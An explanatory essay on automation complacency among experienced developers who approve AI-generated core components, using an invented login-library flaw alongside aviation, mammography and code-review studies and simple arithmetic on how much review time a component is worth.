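# Automation complacency among experienced developers who rely on AI-generated core components

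## What does complacency about generated code mean?

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often or less closely than its actual error rate and the stakes warrant, and so missing its failures. Psychologists developed the idea by studying pilots and other operators who monitor machines that rarely fail. Researchers have begun to ask whether engineers, who now approve large amounts of generated code, become complacent in the same way. Generated code here means any code written by an AI model, from single-line suggestions to the work of agents that plan and carry out whole tasks.

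Suppose a company needs a new login library, the code that lets a program confirm who a user is, and an AI model writes both the library and its tests. When a user signs in, the library issues a token, a signed string that the user's browser sends with every later request. The tests check that the library accepts valid tokens and rejects expired or altered ones, and they all pass. The code is tidy and well commented, and a senior engineer at the company reads it in twenty minutes and approves it. Over the next few months, the payroll, travel and lunch-ordering teams build on it.

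The library never checks which application a token belongs to. This did no harm when only one application was in use. Now anyone who gets hold of an employee's token from the lunch app can use it to log in to payroll as that employee. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker do something the software should forbid. The example is invented, but Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, has released a real login library that an AI model largely wrote.

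### What counts as checking too little

The flaw alone doesn't make this engineer complacent. People also miss vulnerabilities in code that other people wrote, sometimes after reading it carefully. Definitions of complacency vary, but Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) found in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that they generally share three parts: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and performance fails as a result. The engineer was certainly monitoring, and something failed, but we can't settle whether she read less than she should have without a norm for how much reading was required.

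Some researchers have held that one can infer complacency only after an error has occurred. Merritt and colleagues find this somewhat circular, because it defines complacency by its supposed result. Under that definition, an engineer who approved unread code that happened to be sound would also not count as complacent. The alternative is to compare how often people check with how often they ideally should. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated, by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. In that model, the best checking strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was, but participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable checked in a way that incurred a larger penalty.

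A code reviewer has no such model to go by, but a rough version is easy to write down. Let *p* be the chance that the code contains a serious flaw, *d* the chance that one more hour of reading finds it, *L* the loss if the flaw goes out, and *c* the cost of the hour. The extra hour is worth spending when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

With made-up numbers for the login library of *p* = 1/50, *d* = 1/4 and *L* = $1,000,000, the hour is worth $5,000, far more than an engineer's hour costs. If models improve until serious flaws are ten times rarer, it is still worth $500. For a script that formats an internal report, where a flaw might cost $2,000, the same hour is worth $10 at the original flaw rate, so skimming is the right decision.

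Reading generated code quickly isn't complacent in itself. According to Merritt and colleagues, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experimental literature, also points out that turning one's attention to other work may be rational when the automation is highly reliable. Quick reading becomes a problem when a developer reads the login library the way they would read the script.

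Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. An engineer who becomes complacent about generated code is therefore busy, not lazy. She may have spent the hour she saved on review fixing a hard bug in the payments system. Workload can draw attention away from monitoring even when the person doesn't much trust the machine.

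Psychologists also study a personal tendency towards complacency, called complacency potential, which they distinguish from complacent behaviour. Merritt and colleagues tested ten new questionnaire items on 475 online crowd workers. Attitudes to monitoring correlated with how little checking people said they would do in imagined scenarios, but the correlation had a magnitude of 0.42, which left more than 80 percent of the variation unexplained. The figure can't be applied to engineers at work, because it comes from crowd workers' answers to hypothetical questions. It does suggest that even a well-targeted measure of disposition would predict only part of what a reviewer does.

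### Bias, errors and lost skill

Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than the other evidence warrants. A biased engineer has that evidence and follows the machine anyway, whereas a complacent one hasn't looked closely enough to find it. Suppose the engineer had noticed that the library never checks which application a token was issued for, and remembered a break-in at a former employer that began that way. She then reads in the model's description of the change that a valid signature makes further checks unnecessary, so she drops her objection and approves the change.

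That would be a commission error, which means following an automated aid's wrong advice. In the original version of the story, nobody gave her any advice about the missing check. Every test passed, and she took the lack of warnings as a sign that nothing was wrong. This is an omission error, which means missing a problem because the automated aid did not point it out. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues similarly attribute errors after incorrect advice to automation bias and errors after missing advice to complacency. They looked at the first failure after a long run of correct performance, which is roughly the situation of an engineer reviewing her fortieth AI-written change after thirty-nine good ones.

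The matching is useful but loose, and not everyone separates the two terms in the same way. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, follows Joyner and colleagues in describing automation bias as accepting AI output without verification, which is closer to complacency under the definitions above. The distinction is even less clear with code. In a cockpit, the autopilot and the warning light can be separate devices, so one may reveal the other's failure. The model that wrote the login library also wrote its tests and its description, and if it left the application check out of one, it could easily have left it out of all three.

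Deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, happens more slowly. An engineer who hasn't written a token check by hand for several years might read every line of the library with full attention and still not notice what is missing. Telling her to check more carefully would do little good, though it might help a complacent colleague. Farrag lists deskilling separately from bias and complacency, and cites Joyner and colleagues' warning that people may be unable to detect it in themselves. Lisanne Bainbridge raised the same worry in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983, long before AI coding tools.

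### Core components and the path to approval

The login library is a core component, meaning code that much other code depends on and that people seldom re-examine. Other examples are request routing (which decides what part of a program handles an incoming request), caching (which keeps copies of data for quick reuse) and cryptography. Unlike a flaw in the lunch menu page, which affects only that page, a flaw in the login library affects payroll, travel and lunch at the same time, because all three run the same code. It will also affect whatever the company builds on those systems next. One repair can fix all of them once each team installs it. But the payroll team never read the token code, and had a decent reason not to, since people use shared libraries to avoid redoing the work.

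A lot therefore depends on one approval, which usually happens through a pull request, a proposed set of code changes submitted for review (some tools call it a merge request). The author, human or agent, makes the changes on a separate copy of the code and opens the request with a short description. Automated tests run, and then someone other than the author reads the change before the project accepts it, a step called code review. The reviewer works from a diff, a display of the lines added and removed, and can comment, ask for revisions or approve. After approval, somebody merges the change into the shared code, and other teams receive it with the next release. A diff makes it easier to judge the lines it shows than to notice a missing one, such as the line that would compare a token with its application.

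Some teams have changed their review procedure to suit the pace of AI-written code. According to an engineering account from Google Cloud, colleagues in distant time zones avoid 12-hour waits by approving a pull request on condition that its tests pass. AI-generated tests are mandatory, according to the same account, and each pull request comes with an AI-written guide to what changes, what might break and how risky it is. The guide may well direct a reviewer straight to a dangerous line, but the reviewer could also end up relying on AI-generated tests and an AI's estimate of the risk to judge AI-written code.

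### Three ways of depending on generated code

An engineer can write code with an AI and check it, review a colleague's AI-written change, or import a component that someone else generated. The engineer can check quite different things in each case.

A developer who writes code with an AI has the advantage of knowing what she asked for, but how much of the work she sees depends on how she uses the tool. In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a survey of security research, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) sort AI coding systems by what the human still approves. With autocomplete, the developer approves every suggestion before it goes into the file. With a tool that edits many files, she approves each set of changes as a diff. With an autonomous agent, she approves only the finished outcome, such as a pull request, and Jha and colleagues identify this as the point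 where flaws can reach shared systems before anyone has checked them. The same agent can work in either of the last two ways, so "I checked it" can mean very different amounts of reading. If a company requires one reader besides the author and counts the model as the author, the engineer who wrote the prompt can be that reader, and no second person has to look at the code.

A colleague who reviews the change sees the diff and the description but usually not the prompts or the abandoned attempts, and he may not know which lines a model wrote. He could expect the author of hand-written code to remember why a check was missing, but the author of a generated change may never have thought about it. The author and the reviewer may also each assume that the other read the code closely. When the reviewer skims, it is hard to tell whether he trusts the model or the author, and only trust in the model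 concerns automation.

The payroll team, which imports the finished library, has no diff to review. They see a name, a version number, some documentation and a respected engineer's approval, and in practice they check only whether login works. They may not know that an AI model wrote any of it, and in that case their lack of scrutiny is the ordinary trust that programmers have always placed in libraries. That trust can do as much damage as complacency about AI, but a study would be wrong to count it as the same thing.

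It is hard to determine how much code now reaches people in these ways. In *Cloud Next ’26*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said that 75 percent of the company's new code was AI-generated and approved by engineers in April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous autumn. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives 25 percent for 2024. Pichai does not explain how Google counts, so it is unclear how a half-line accepted from autocomplete compares with a file that an agent wrote alone.

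A narrower measure, the share of merge requests made by AI agents, gives a much smaller number. The Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton analysed work records from more than 700 software companies and found that agents were responsible for 10.8 percent of merge requests as of March 2026, although 95 percent of the companies had adopted coding agents (UA.News, *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*). This figure and Google's can both be right, because a developer who accepts AI suggestions all day and then opens the pull request herself could raise a count like Google's without adding to the agents' share. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that nobody has measured the share of AI-generated code for the whole industry. The closest available figure is from a survey by the code-analysis company Sonar, whose respondents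 estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of their code in 2025.

### Does experience protect the checker?

According to Pichai, an engineer at Google approves all of that generated code, so its safety depends partly on how well the engineer checks it. Jha and colleagues suggest that experienced developers "may be able to" inspect and validate generated code, while people with little programming knowledge may have difficulty finding its vulnerabilities. But Merritt and colleagues note that researchers have observed complacency in both expert and novice operators of automation, though the research they cite is largely on aviation and similar monitoring tasks, not software.

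Both could be right, because they concern different things. The senior engineer in the example knows that a library like this should check which application a token is for, but that knowledge didn't help her in those twenty minutes because she never stopped at the place where the check should have been. Long practice might make an engineer much better at recognising a flaw she is looking at without making her more likely to look. It might even make her less likely to look, if her experience includes a few hundred AI-written changes that turned out fine.

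## Why do people check reliable machines less?

The worry that people stop checking machines with a good record is much older than AI coding tools. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in process plants, where computers had taken over controls that people used to work by hand. A designer who considers the operator unreliable automates as much as possible, leaving the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Usually that means watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at this kind of watching and slowly lose the skill they would need to take over.

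Monitoring a machine is hard partly because the machine was chosen for doing the task better than a person. A computer can weigh more variables than a person can, and faster, so nobody can follow each decision as it happens. Operators can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and they know less about the current state of the process than they would if they were running it by hand. Bainbridge points out that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that understanding. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

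Only some of this applies to code. A plant keeps running while the operator thinks, but a pull request waits, so a reviewer can spend a whole afternoon on ten lines. Still, the engineer who approved the login library in twenty minutes did roughly what the plant operator does when she judged that it looked acceptable. If she had written the token code herself, a dozen small decisions, including which applications the tokens were for, would have been fresh in her mind when she reached the point where the missing check belonged. As a reviewer, she started without that context.

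*The ironies of human factors* (2025), which returns to Bainbridge's paper, criticises the habit of treating variation in human performance as a liability to remove or control, and calls that variation indispensable. This seems right about code review. Variation includes lapses, but it also includes a reviewer dropping her routine one afternoon and wondering what would happen to a token from the lunch app.

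### Four gauges and a green light

Bainbridge argued from other people's studies and from plants she knew about. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested part of her argument directly in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Across two experiments, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a PC. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what appears to be the first experiment, which involved 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

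Each participant did three tasks at once. She used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window. She kept two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off as flow rates changed and pumps occasionally failed. She also had to watch four temperature and pressure gauges, though the computer handled much of this task. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a pointer on one of the gauges moved off centre. If the automation caught the fault, a red light came on and the computer fixed it in four seconds. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer herself and press a key. This set-up encourages omission errors, much as the login library's passing tests did.

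Half the participants used an automated aid whose reliability stayed constant. For some of them it caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, and for the rest it caught only 9. The other half used an aid that alternated between those two levels from block to block. Parasuraman and colleagues expected the constant aid to cause more complacency. They drew on psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed attitude that a person forms on first encountering a device and strengthens each time the device behaves the same way.

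In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly. In each of the next eleven blocks, the people with the changeable aid caught significantly more of its failures. After the fourth block they were catching more than 80 percent, while the people with the steady aid stayed at a low level. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that participants in the 1993 study detected over 70 percent of faults when they watched the gauges without automation. So people missed a fair number of faults even without automation, and a steady aid made them miss more.

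For the last twenty minutes the experimenters switched the automation off, so participants had to catch all sixteen faults in each block themselves. The people who had worked with the steady aid improved, but they never caught up with the others. Inattention would have done the most damage in this period, because an aid that catches 14 of 16 faults leaves only two for a person to miss.

The quality of the steady aid mattered surprisingly little. People whose aid missed seven faults in every block did not do significantly better than people whose aid missed two. Consistency, rather than quality, seems to have lowered their guard. This isn't settled, because Merritt and colleagues cite another experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than they caught by hand. If the finding holds for code, a predictably mediocre model could make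 a reviewer about as complacent as an excellent one, but that is a guess, since nobody in these experiments reviewed code.

In the 1993 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues also removed the joystick and fuel-tank tasks and had people monitor only the gauges. Participants then detected faults very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. This shows that they could see the faults but missed them when they had other tasks to do.

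These results have limits. Gouraud and colleagues note that the participants were not pilots. The aid missed between one fault in eight and almost half of them, which is far worse than most automation that people rely on. In 1992 Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also limit performance with aids that are at least 99 percent reliable, but they did not test any. Some of the inattention may also have been obedience, because the experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel since the gauges would be automated, then added that the automation was imperfect and that they had to supervise it. Obedience can't explain the difference between the groups, because everyone got the same instructions. But many developers have probably been told something similar, which is to let the agent write the code, concentrate on the product, and remember to check the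 agent's work.

### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey based their 2010 account of complacency on results like these. They consider the machine's record as well as the competition between tasks. The engineer's review and her payments bug compete for her attention, and as far as she knows, the model's last thirty-nine changes were fine. She therefore shifts attention from the review, which seems to need her less, to the bug. When she sees nothing go wrong, she shifts a little more the next time.

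Gouraud and colleagues recount an accident that shows how far the shift can go. The crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011, flying in clear weather, were concentrating on a red light in the cockpit. They didn't notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending, and it crashed.

Researchers have also tracked people's eyes, which gives better evidence about attention than counting misses does. Merritt and colleagues cite a study in which operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Two other teams moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, and people still became complacent. Merritt and colleagues conclude that people's attention moves away, not just their eyes. A code reviewer can likewise scroll through all of the right file while thinking about a bug elsewhere.

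The attention that automation frees doesn't always go to other work. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew the approach before landing and answered occasional questions about what they were thinking. The pilots' minds wandered more when more of the flying was automated and they had nothing to do to the system. They could have used the time to plan the rest of the flight, but they tended to think about unrelated things. Gouraud and colleagues suspect that mind wandering and complacency are linked, but they say it is unclear which leads to the other.

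The lack of feedback, the last step in the account, may do the most harm. In the gauge experiment, a fault that nobody caught disappeared after ten seconds. The pointer returned to the middle and the green light had stayed on throughout, so a participant who missed the fault had little reason to think anything had happened. Vulnerabilities can go unnoticed in the same way for much longer. A login library with a missing check works normally until someone attacks it, and by then the reviewer may have moved to another team.

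A reviewer can learn little from a clean record. Suppose, for illustration, that one generated change in fifty has a serious flaw and that her quick reading catches a quarter of the flaws. The chance that she notices nothing wrong in thirty-nine changes is 82 percent. If the model were ten times better, with a flaw in one change in five hundred, the chance would be 98 percent. She would probably see a clean record in either case, so it hardly helps her tell a risky model from a good one. If the clean record persuades her to read faster, and she catches only one flaw in twenty, the two chances rise to 96 percent and more than 99 percent, so less careful reading makes either model look more reliable.

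### Long watches and rare faults

Two other things make people miss faults, and both are easily mistaken for complacency. The first is how long they have been watching. Bainbridge concluded from "vigilance" studies, which began with Mackworth's work published in 1950, that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Later writers mostly agree. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe and Tyndall, 2025) argues that perfect vigilance is impossible in principle. Bainbridge proposed monitoring with an automatic alarm, but she saw that someone would then have to notice if the alarm stopped working.

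The half-hour limit doesn't apply directly to reading code. Mackworth's kind of task means waiting for something to happen, whereas token-handling code gives the reviewer something to check on every line. Reviewers do get tired, but fatigue from reading dense material is a different problem from boredom while watching a quiet screen. Approving one good change after another for several months is perhaps closer to watching the screen, although the reviewer gets breaks in between.

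The other effect is that people detect a smaller share of targets when targets are rare. Gouraud and colleagues cite an experiment by Manly and colleagues that used a go/no-go task, in which people respond to most items but hold back for a particular one. People detected a larger share of these critical signals when they occurred more often, a correlation Gouraud and colleagues call striking. If models improve and serious flaws become rarer, code reviewers may miss a larger share of those that remain, even if they read as carefully as before. One could plant artificial failures to keep people alert, but Bainbridge warned that operators would then stop trusting the system.

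Neither effect explains the gauge experiment. Both groups worked for the same length of time, so a decline over time should have hurt them equally. People who had seven failures to catch in each block did no better than people who had two, so rarity doesn't explain the result. That leaves the steady aid's effect on attention, which is what Parasuraman and colleagues meant by complacency. The causes are much harder to separate outside a laboratory. When a reviewer misses a flaw at the end of a long day, in the fortieth change from a model that rarely makes mistakes, all three could have contributed.

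### Is it complacency or good sense?

In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on accident investigation, Moray and Inagaki (2000) object that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". They hold that someone who checks a reliable machine less often is complacent only if she checks it less often than is optimal. A person with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even one who divides her attention perfectly will miss some signals. A missed signal therefore doesn't show that she was checking too little.

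Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, go further and use complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion about the mind that passes for a scientific explanation. They first object that a folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts. Merritt and colleagues object to a similar circularity, in which the missed flaw is the only evidence of the complacency that is supposed to explain it. Dekker and Hollnagel also argue that no evidence could prove a folk model wrong, and that people apply such models to situations they were never meant to cover.

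It is easy to find the word "complacency" stretched beyond the monitoring of automation. According to Aerossurance, Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005 and found "complacency and over familiarity" to be the most common factor, present in 75 percent. In one near miss at Bessacarr, near Doncaster, a team walked back along a line with trains running because they had done the same thing earlier that day without trouble. This is a recognisable human failing, but the team had no automated aid to monitor. If the same word covers this team, a pilot with an autopilot and an engineer with a pull request, it doesn't explain much about any of them.

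Parasuraman and two co-authors answered critics of this kind in 2008. They defended three ideas related to complacency: situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you), mental workload and trust. Citing a large body of experiments, they argued that researchers can measure each one through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, separately from how well people perform. If so, researchers can test a claim about trust, and possibly find it false, without waiting for an accident.

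Complacency meets that standard better than Dekker and Hollnagel allow, though not perfectly. The gauge experiment began with a falsifiable prediction that people would do worse with a steady aid than with a changeable one. But the experimenters inferred complacency from missed faults, which is the circular reasoning the critics object to. The eye-tracking studies partly avoid this problem because they measure where people look separately from whether they miss faults.

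The experiment also partly answers Moray and Inagaki. The people with the changeable aid caught more failures and did not do significantly worse with the joystick or the fuel. The people with the steady aid could therefore have watched the gauges better without measurably hurting their other tasks, so they seem to have checked less often than was optimal. But the extra watching may have taken effort that nobody measured.

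When Bagheri and Jamieson applied their model of ideal checking from *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation, whose checking incurred the larger penalty, became more efficient over time. If a good record steadily wore attention away, their efficiency should have fallen. Bagheri and Jamieson took the improvement as a reason to doubt that complacency caused the poor monitoring. Perhaps those participants were still learning how to divide their attention. The critics' objection is therefore strong against calling a reviewer complacent after a vulnerability is found, but weaker against the claim that a consistently reliable aid can draw attention away from its own failures.

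### How much reading is a component worth?

The optimal rate follows from the earlier rule, *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, under which the chance of a flaw, times the chance that an hour's reading finds it, times the loss, must exceed the cost of the hour. To use made-up figures, suppose that an engineer's hour costs $200, each hour of reading finds a quarter of the remaining flaws, and a flaw costs $50,000 for every system that depends on the component.

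Suppose an engineer is reviewing a component that one system uses, written by a model that leaves a serious flaw in one component in fifty. If an hour of reading has a one-in-four chance of finding a flaw, and finding it saves $50,000, the first hour is worth 1/50 × 1/4 × $50,000, or $250. That is more than her time costs, so she should read for an hour. The second hour is worth only about $190, because the first has already found some of the flaws, and that is less than her time costs. If the model improves until flaws are ten times rarer, the first hour is worth only $25, and she shouldn't spend it. She is then right to read less than she used to, even though she will miss almost every flaw that does turn up.

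If twenty systems depend on the same component, the loss rises to $1 million. Even with the better model, the first hour of checking is then worth $500, and the engineer should keep checking for four hours. The table gives the number of whole hours that are worth their cost in each case.

| Systems that depend on the component | Loss from a flaw | Flaw in 1 of 50 | Flaw in 1 of 500 | Flaw in 1 of 5,000 |
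|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | $1 million | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| 400 | $20 million | 22 | 14 | 6 |

With these numbers, making flaws ten times rarer cuts the ideal reading time by about eight hours, if it was at least that long to begin with. Multiplying the number of dependent systems by twenty adds about ten hours back. The loss may not grow in proportion to the number of systems, since an attacker might break into only one of the twenty, or might use the first to get into the rest. But the general point doesn't depend on the exact figures. How much reading is worthwhile depends on *p* multiplied by *L*, so even a large fall in *p* may not justify a quick skim if *L* is rising at the same time.

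The arithmetic also illustrates Moray and Inagaki's point that missing a flaw doesn't prove complacency. With twenty systems and a flaw in one component in five hundred, an engineer should read for the full four hours, but she will still miss 32 percent of the flaws. If one of the flaws she misses lets an attacker into payroll, an investigator might well mistakenly call her complacent.

An engineer gets some sense of *p*, though a poor one, from every change she reviews. She may get no sense of *L*, because a diff doesn't show how many systems will depend on the code, and for a new library even its author may not know. The payroll, travel and lunch-ordering teams built on the login library after she had approved it. So her reading time will tend to follow her sense of *p*, and will shrink as the model's record gets longer, whether or not the code has become more important.

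The formula also treats *d* as fixed, but it probably isn't. If people find a smaller share of flaws as flaws become rarer, then *d* falls along with *p*, and each hour of reading is worth less for two reasons. In a core component, where *L* is large, the more sensible response is to find a way of checking that catches more flaws per hour, although the formula taken literally favors reading even less. Moray and Inagaki meant something close to this when they pointed to the design of the system rather than the person working in it.

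The reviewer also spends her own time checking, while most of the loss from a flaw falls on the teams that run payroll and travel. If she counts only the $50,000 that a flaw would cost her own team, then with the better model she should spend no time on the library. If she counts the loss to the whole company, she should spend four hours. An engineer who skims in that situation may be accurately weighing the time and losses she can see, and telling her to be less complacent won't change them.

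## Does expertise protect the person who checks?

The people who watched the four gauges were not pilots, but experts became complacent too in the studies that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, and simple practice did not overcome this. Automation bias also affected both experts and beginners. They concluded that training and instructions can't prevent this bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals, so a second reader of the login library might just have agreed with the first.

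Automation can make both experts and beginners complacent without affecting them equally. For example, it might make an expert miss 2 percent more failures and a beginner 40 percent more. The finding about practice may simply reflect that people who work with a reliable machine practise mostly when nothing is wrong. An engineer who has approved two hundred generated changes may have had little practice at finding faults in them.

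For *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of aircraft with computerised "glass" cockpits in simulated flights where they could make both omission and commission errors. The experimenters varied how accountable they held the pilots for their performance, but this had no significant effect. When they reanalysed the data, they found that some pilots felt accountable anyway, both for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation. Those pilots were significantly more likely to double-check the automation against other cues, and less likely to make errors.

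Feeling accountable may not have made the pilots check, since careful pilots might simply describe themselves that way. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a company would gain much by adding a box to each pull request that reads "I take responsibility for this change", because such a box is closer to the outside pressure that made no difference.

Pilots who described their decisions afterwards were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Expertise could plausibly make this worse, because an expert knows which cues normally go together. If every login library the engineer had ever written checked which application a token was for, she might honestly recall seeing that check in this one. An investigator would then learn very little by asking her whether she had looked.

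### Radiologists with good and bad advice

Mosier and colleagues showed that professional pilots make these errors, but measuring how much experience helps requires comparing people with different amounts of it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison with 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms and assigned every one a BI-RADS category, a standard label that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category each time. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

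| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience reduced radiologists' tendency to follow wrong AI suggestions but did not eliminate it. Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists got between two and three right on average, and very experienced ones got between five and six. Moderate experience helped very little. The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the field, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). That group had only five people, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

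The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were right, so the value of expertise is hard to see in everyday results. If the AI were wrong on one mammogram in a hundred and the radiologists behaved as they did in the experiment, the very experienced group would be correct 81.9 percent of the time and the inexperienced group 79.1 percent, a gap of less than three points. On the mammograms where the AI erred, the gap would be almost 26 points. A software company that compared its junior and senior reviewers on ordinary AI-generated changes might wrongly conclude that it hardly mattered who did the reviewing.

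Dratsch and colleagues compared readings made with good suggestions to readings made with bad ones, rather than to unaided readings. The differences in the table therefore combine the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice, and the harm alone could be much smaller. The likely kind of error also differs from the login library case, because the radiologists were given wrong advice, whereas the engineer had passing tests and no warning.

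### When the AI misses the cancer

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to the engineer's in *Automation bias in action*. They tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first interpreted 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI tool, which marked suspicious regions and gave each one a score. The tool had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases.

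The median reader caught 71 percent of those 14 cancers (about ten) without the tool and 39 percent (between five and six) with it. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the fall, because the readers can't have forgotten much about mammograms in six weeks, and remembering any of the cases should have helped them.

They also seem to have kept looking. In the cancer cases that the tool missed, their eyes settled on a spot 0.44 times a second with the tool and 0.47 times without it, a drop of about 6 percent, while the share of cancers they caught fell by 45 percent. Perhaps they looked at nearly as much of the image but didn't worry about what they saw because the tool hadn't marked it. An engineer might do the same with a line of token code that seems slightly odd but passes its tests.

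Another result complicates this explanation. In 14 cancer-free cases that the tool had marked anyway, readers raised fewer false alarms with the tool than without it, although obeying its marks should have led them to raise more. They correctly cleared 39 percent of these cases with the tool and 21 percent without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press account of the work, describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the tool. The tool put three marks on it, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and only two readers then raised an alarm. The low scores may have reassured them.

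The readers may also have become more reluctant to call anything suspicious by the second round. That would lower the share of cancers they caught and raise the share of healthy cases they cleared, whether or not they were biased towards the tool. Every reader worked without AI first, so the design can't fully separate the tool's effect from a change over time. The test set was also unusual, because the tool was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases. AuntMinnie calls the work a pilot and reports that its authors want it used mainly to design future studies.

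AI can still help radiologists overall. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes a study in which AI support made them more accurate at detecting breast cancer on screening mammograms. A tool that finds many cancers radiologists would have missed can raise the total they detect, even if they now overlook some they would have caught alone. But higher overall accuracy doesn't help a patient whose cancer the tool misses, and in software an attacker needs only one missed flaw.

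### Thirty developers and seven flaws

The radiologists had spent years doing the very task on which researchers tested them. Most experienced developers have spent their years building software, which is a different thing from finding ways to break into it. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand, without AI. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types:

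- **Cross-site scripting** lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser.
- **Cross-site request forgery** makes a logged-in user's browser send a request that the user never intended.
- **SQL injection** lets an attacker slip commands to the database into ordinary input, such as a search box.

None of the 30 reviewers found all seven. The researchers concluded that more experience does not necessarily make a reviewer more accurate or effective. This does not mean that experience makes no difference. With 30 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

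The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference between good and poor reviewers may be willingness to speak up. Suppose one reviewer raises twenty concerns and another raises five, and each is right a fifth of the time. The first finds four of the seven flaws, while the second finds only one. A senior engineer who has learned not to delay colleagues with doubtful objections could therefore find fewer vulnerabilities than a nervous junior, even if she understands the code better. Nobody tested this explanation in the experiment, but it would help explain the weak link with experience.

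Years of programming don't guarantee knowledge of security. Dark Reading's *Most Application Developers Don't Know Security, But Can Learn* (2013) covers a 15-question quiz on secure coding that the consulting firm Denim Group gave to some 600 developers. The average score was 59 percent, and developers with more than seven years of experience did no better. Most participants had received fewer than three days of security training. The quiz is old, came from a company rather than a university, and didn't test whether developers could find a flaw in a diff. But the result makes sense, because a developer can work for a decade on search pages or billing reports without having to decide whether a token is valid.

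Even developers who know about security may not think about it when they review code. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, of whom 84 percent had at least three years of professional experience and 62 percent reviewed code several times a week or more. Only nine mentioned security when asked which issues they focused on during review, although 105 worked on security-sensitive software. Once the survey brought up security, 111 said they always considered it.

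Some of the 111 may have thought security too obvious to list, or given the answer they felt they should give. Braz and Bacchelli suspect that developers consider security less often than they report, and that some disregard it because of what they assume about their application. Either way, it would be unwise to rely on reviewers' own descriptions of what they check. Developers can also misjudge their own performance. Farrag cites a trial by the evaluation group METR in which 16 experienced developers expected AI tools to make them 24 percent faster but were 19 percent slower, though the trial measured speed, not security.

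Feedback might correct such mistakes. A radiologist may eventually hear that a patient whose scan she cleared had cancer, but a code reviewer seldom learns what she missed, so years of uneventful approvals could make her more confident without making her better at catching errors.

### Knowing what should be there

Specific expertise does help, and is sometimes necessary. Many token formats include a field that names the application a token is for. An authentication specialist knows about that field and the attack that ignoring it allows, so she can search the login library for the line that reads it. An equally able generalist may not know that such a line should exist, and if she doesn't, spending another hour reading the code would help her little.

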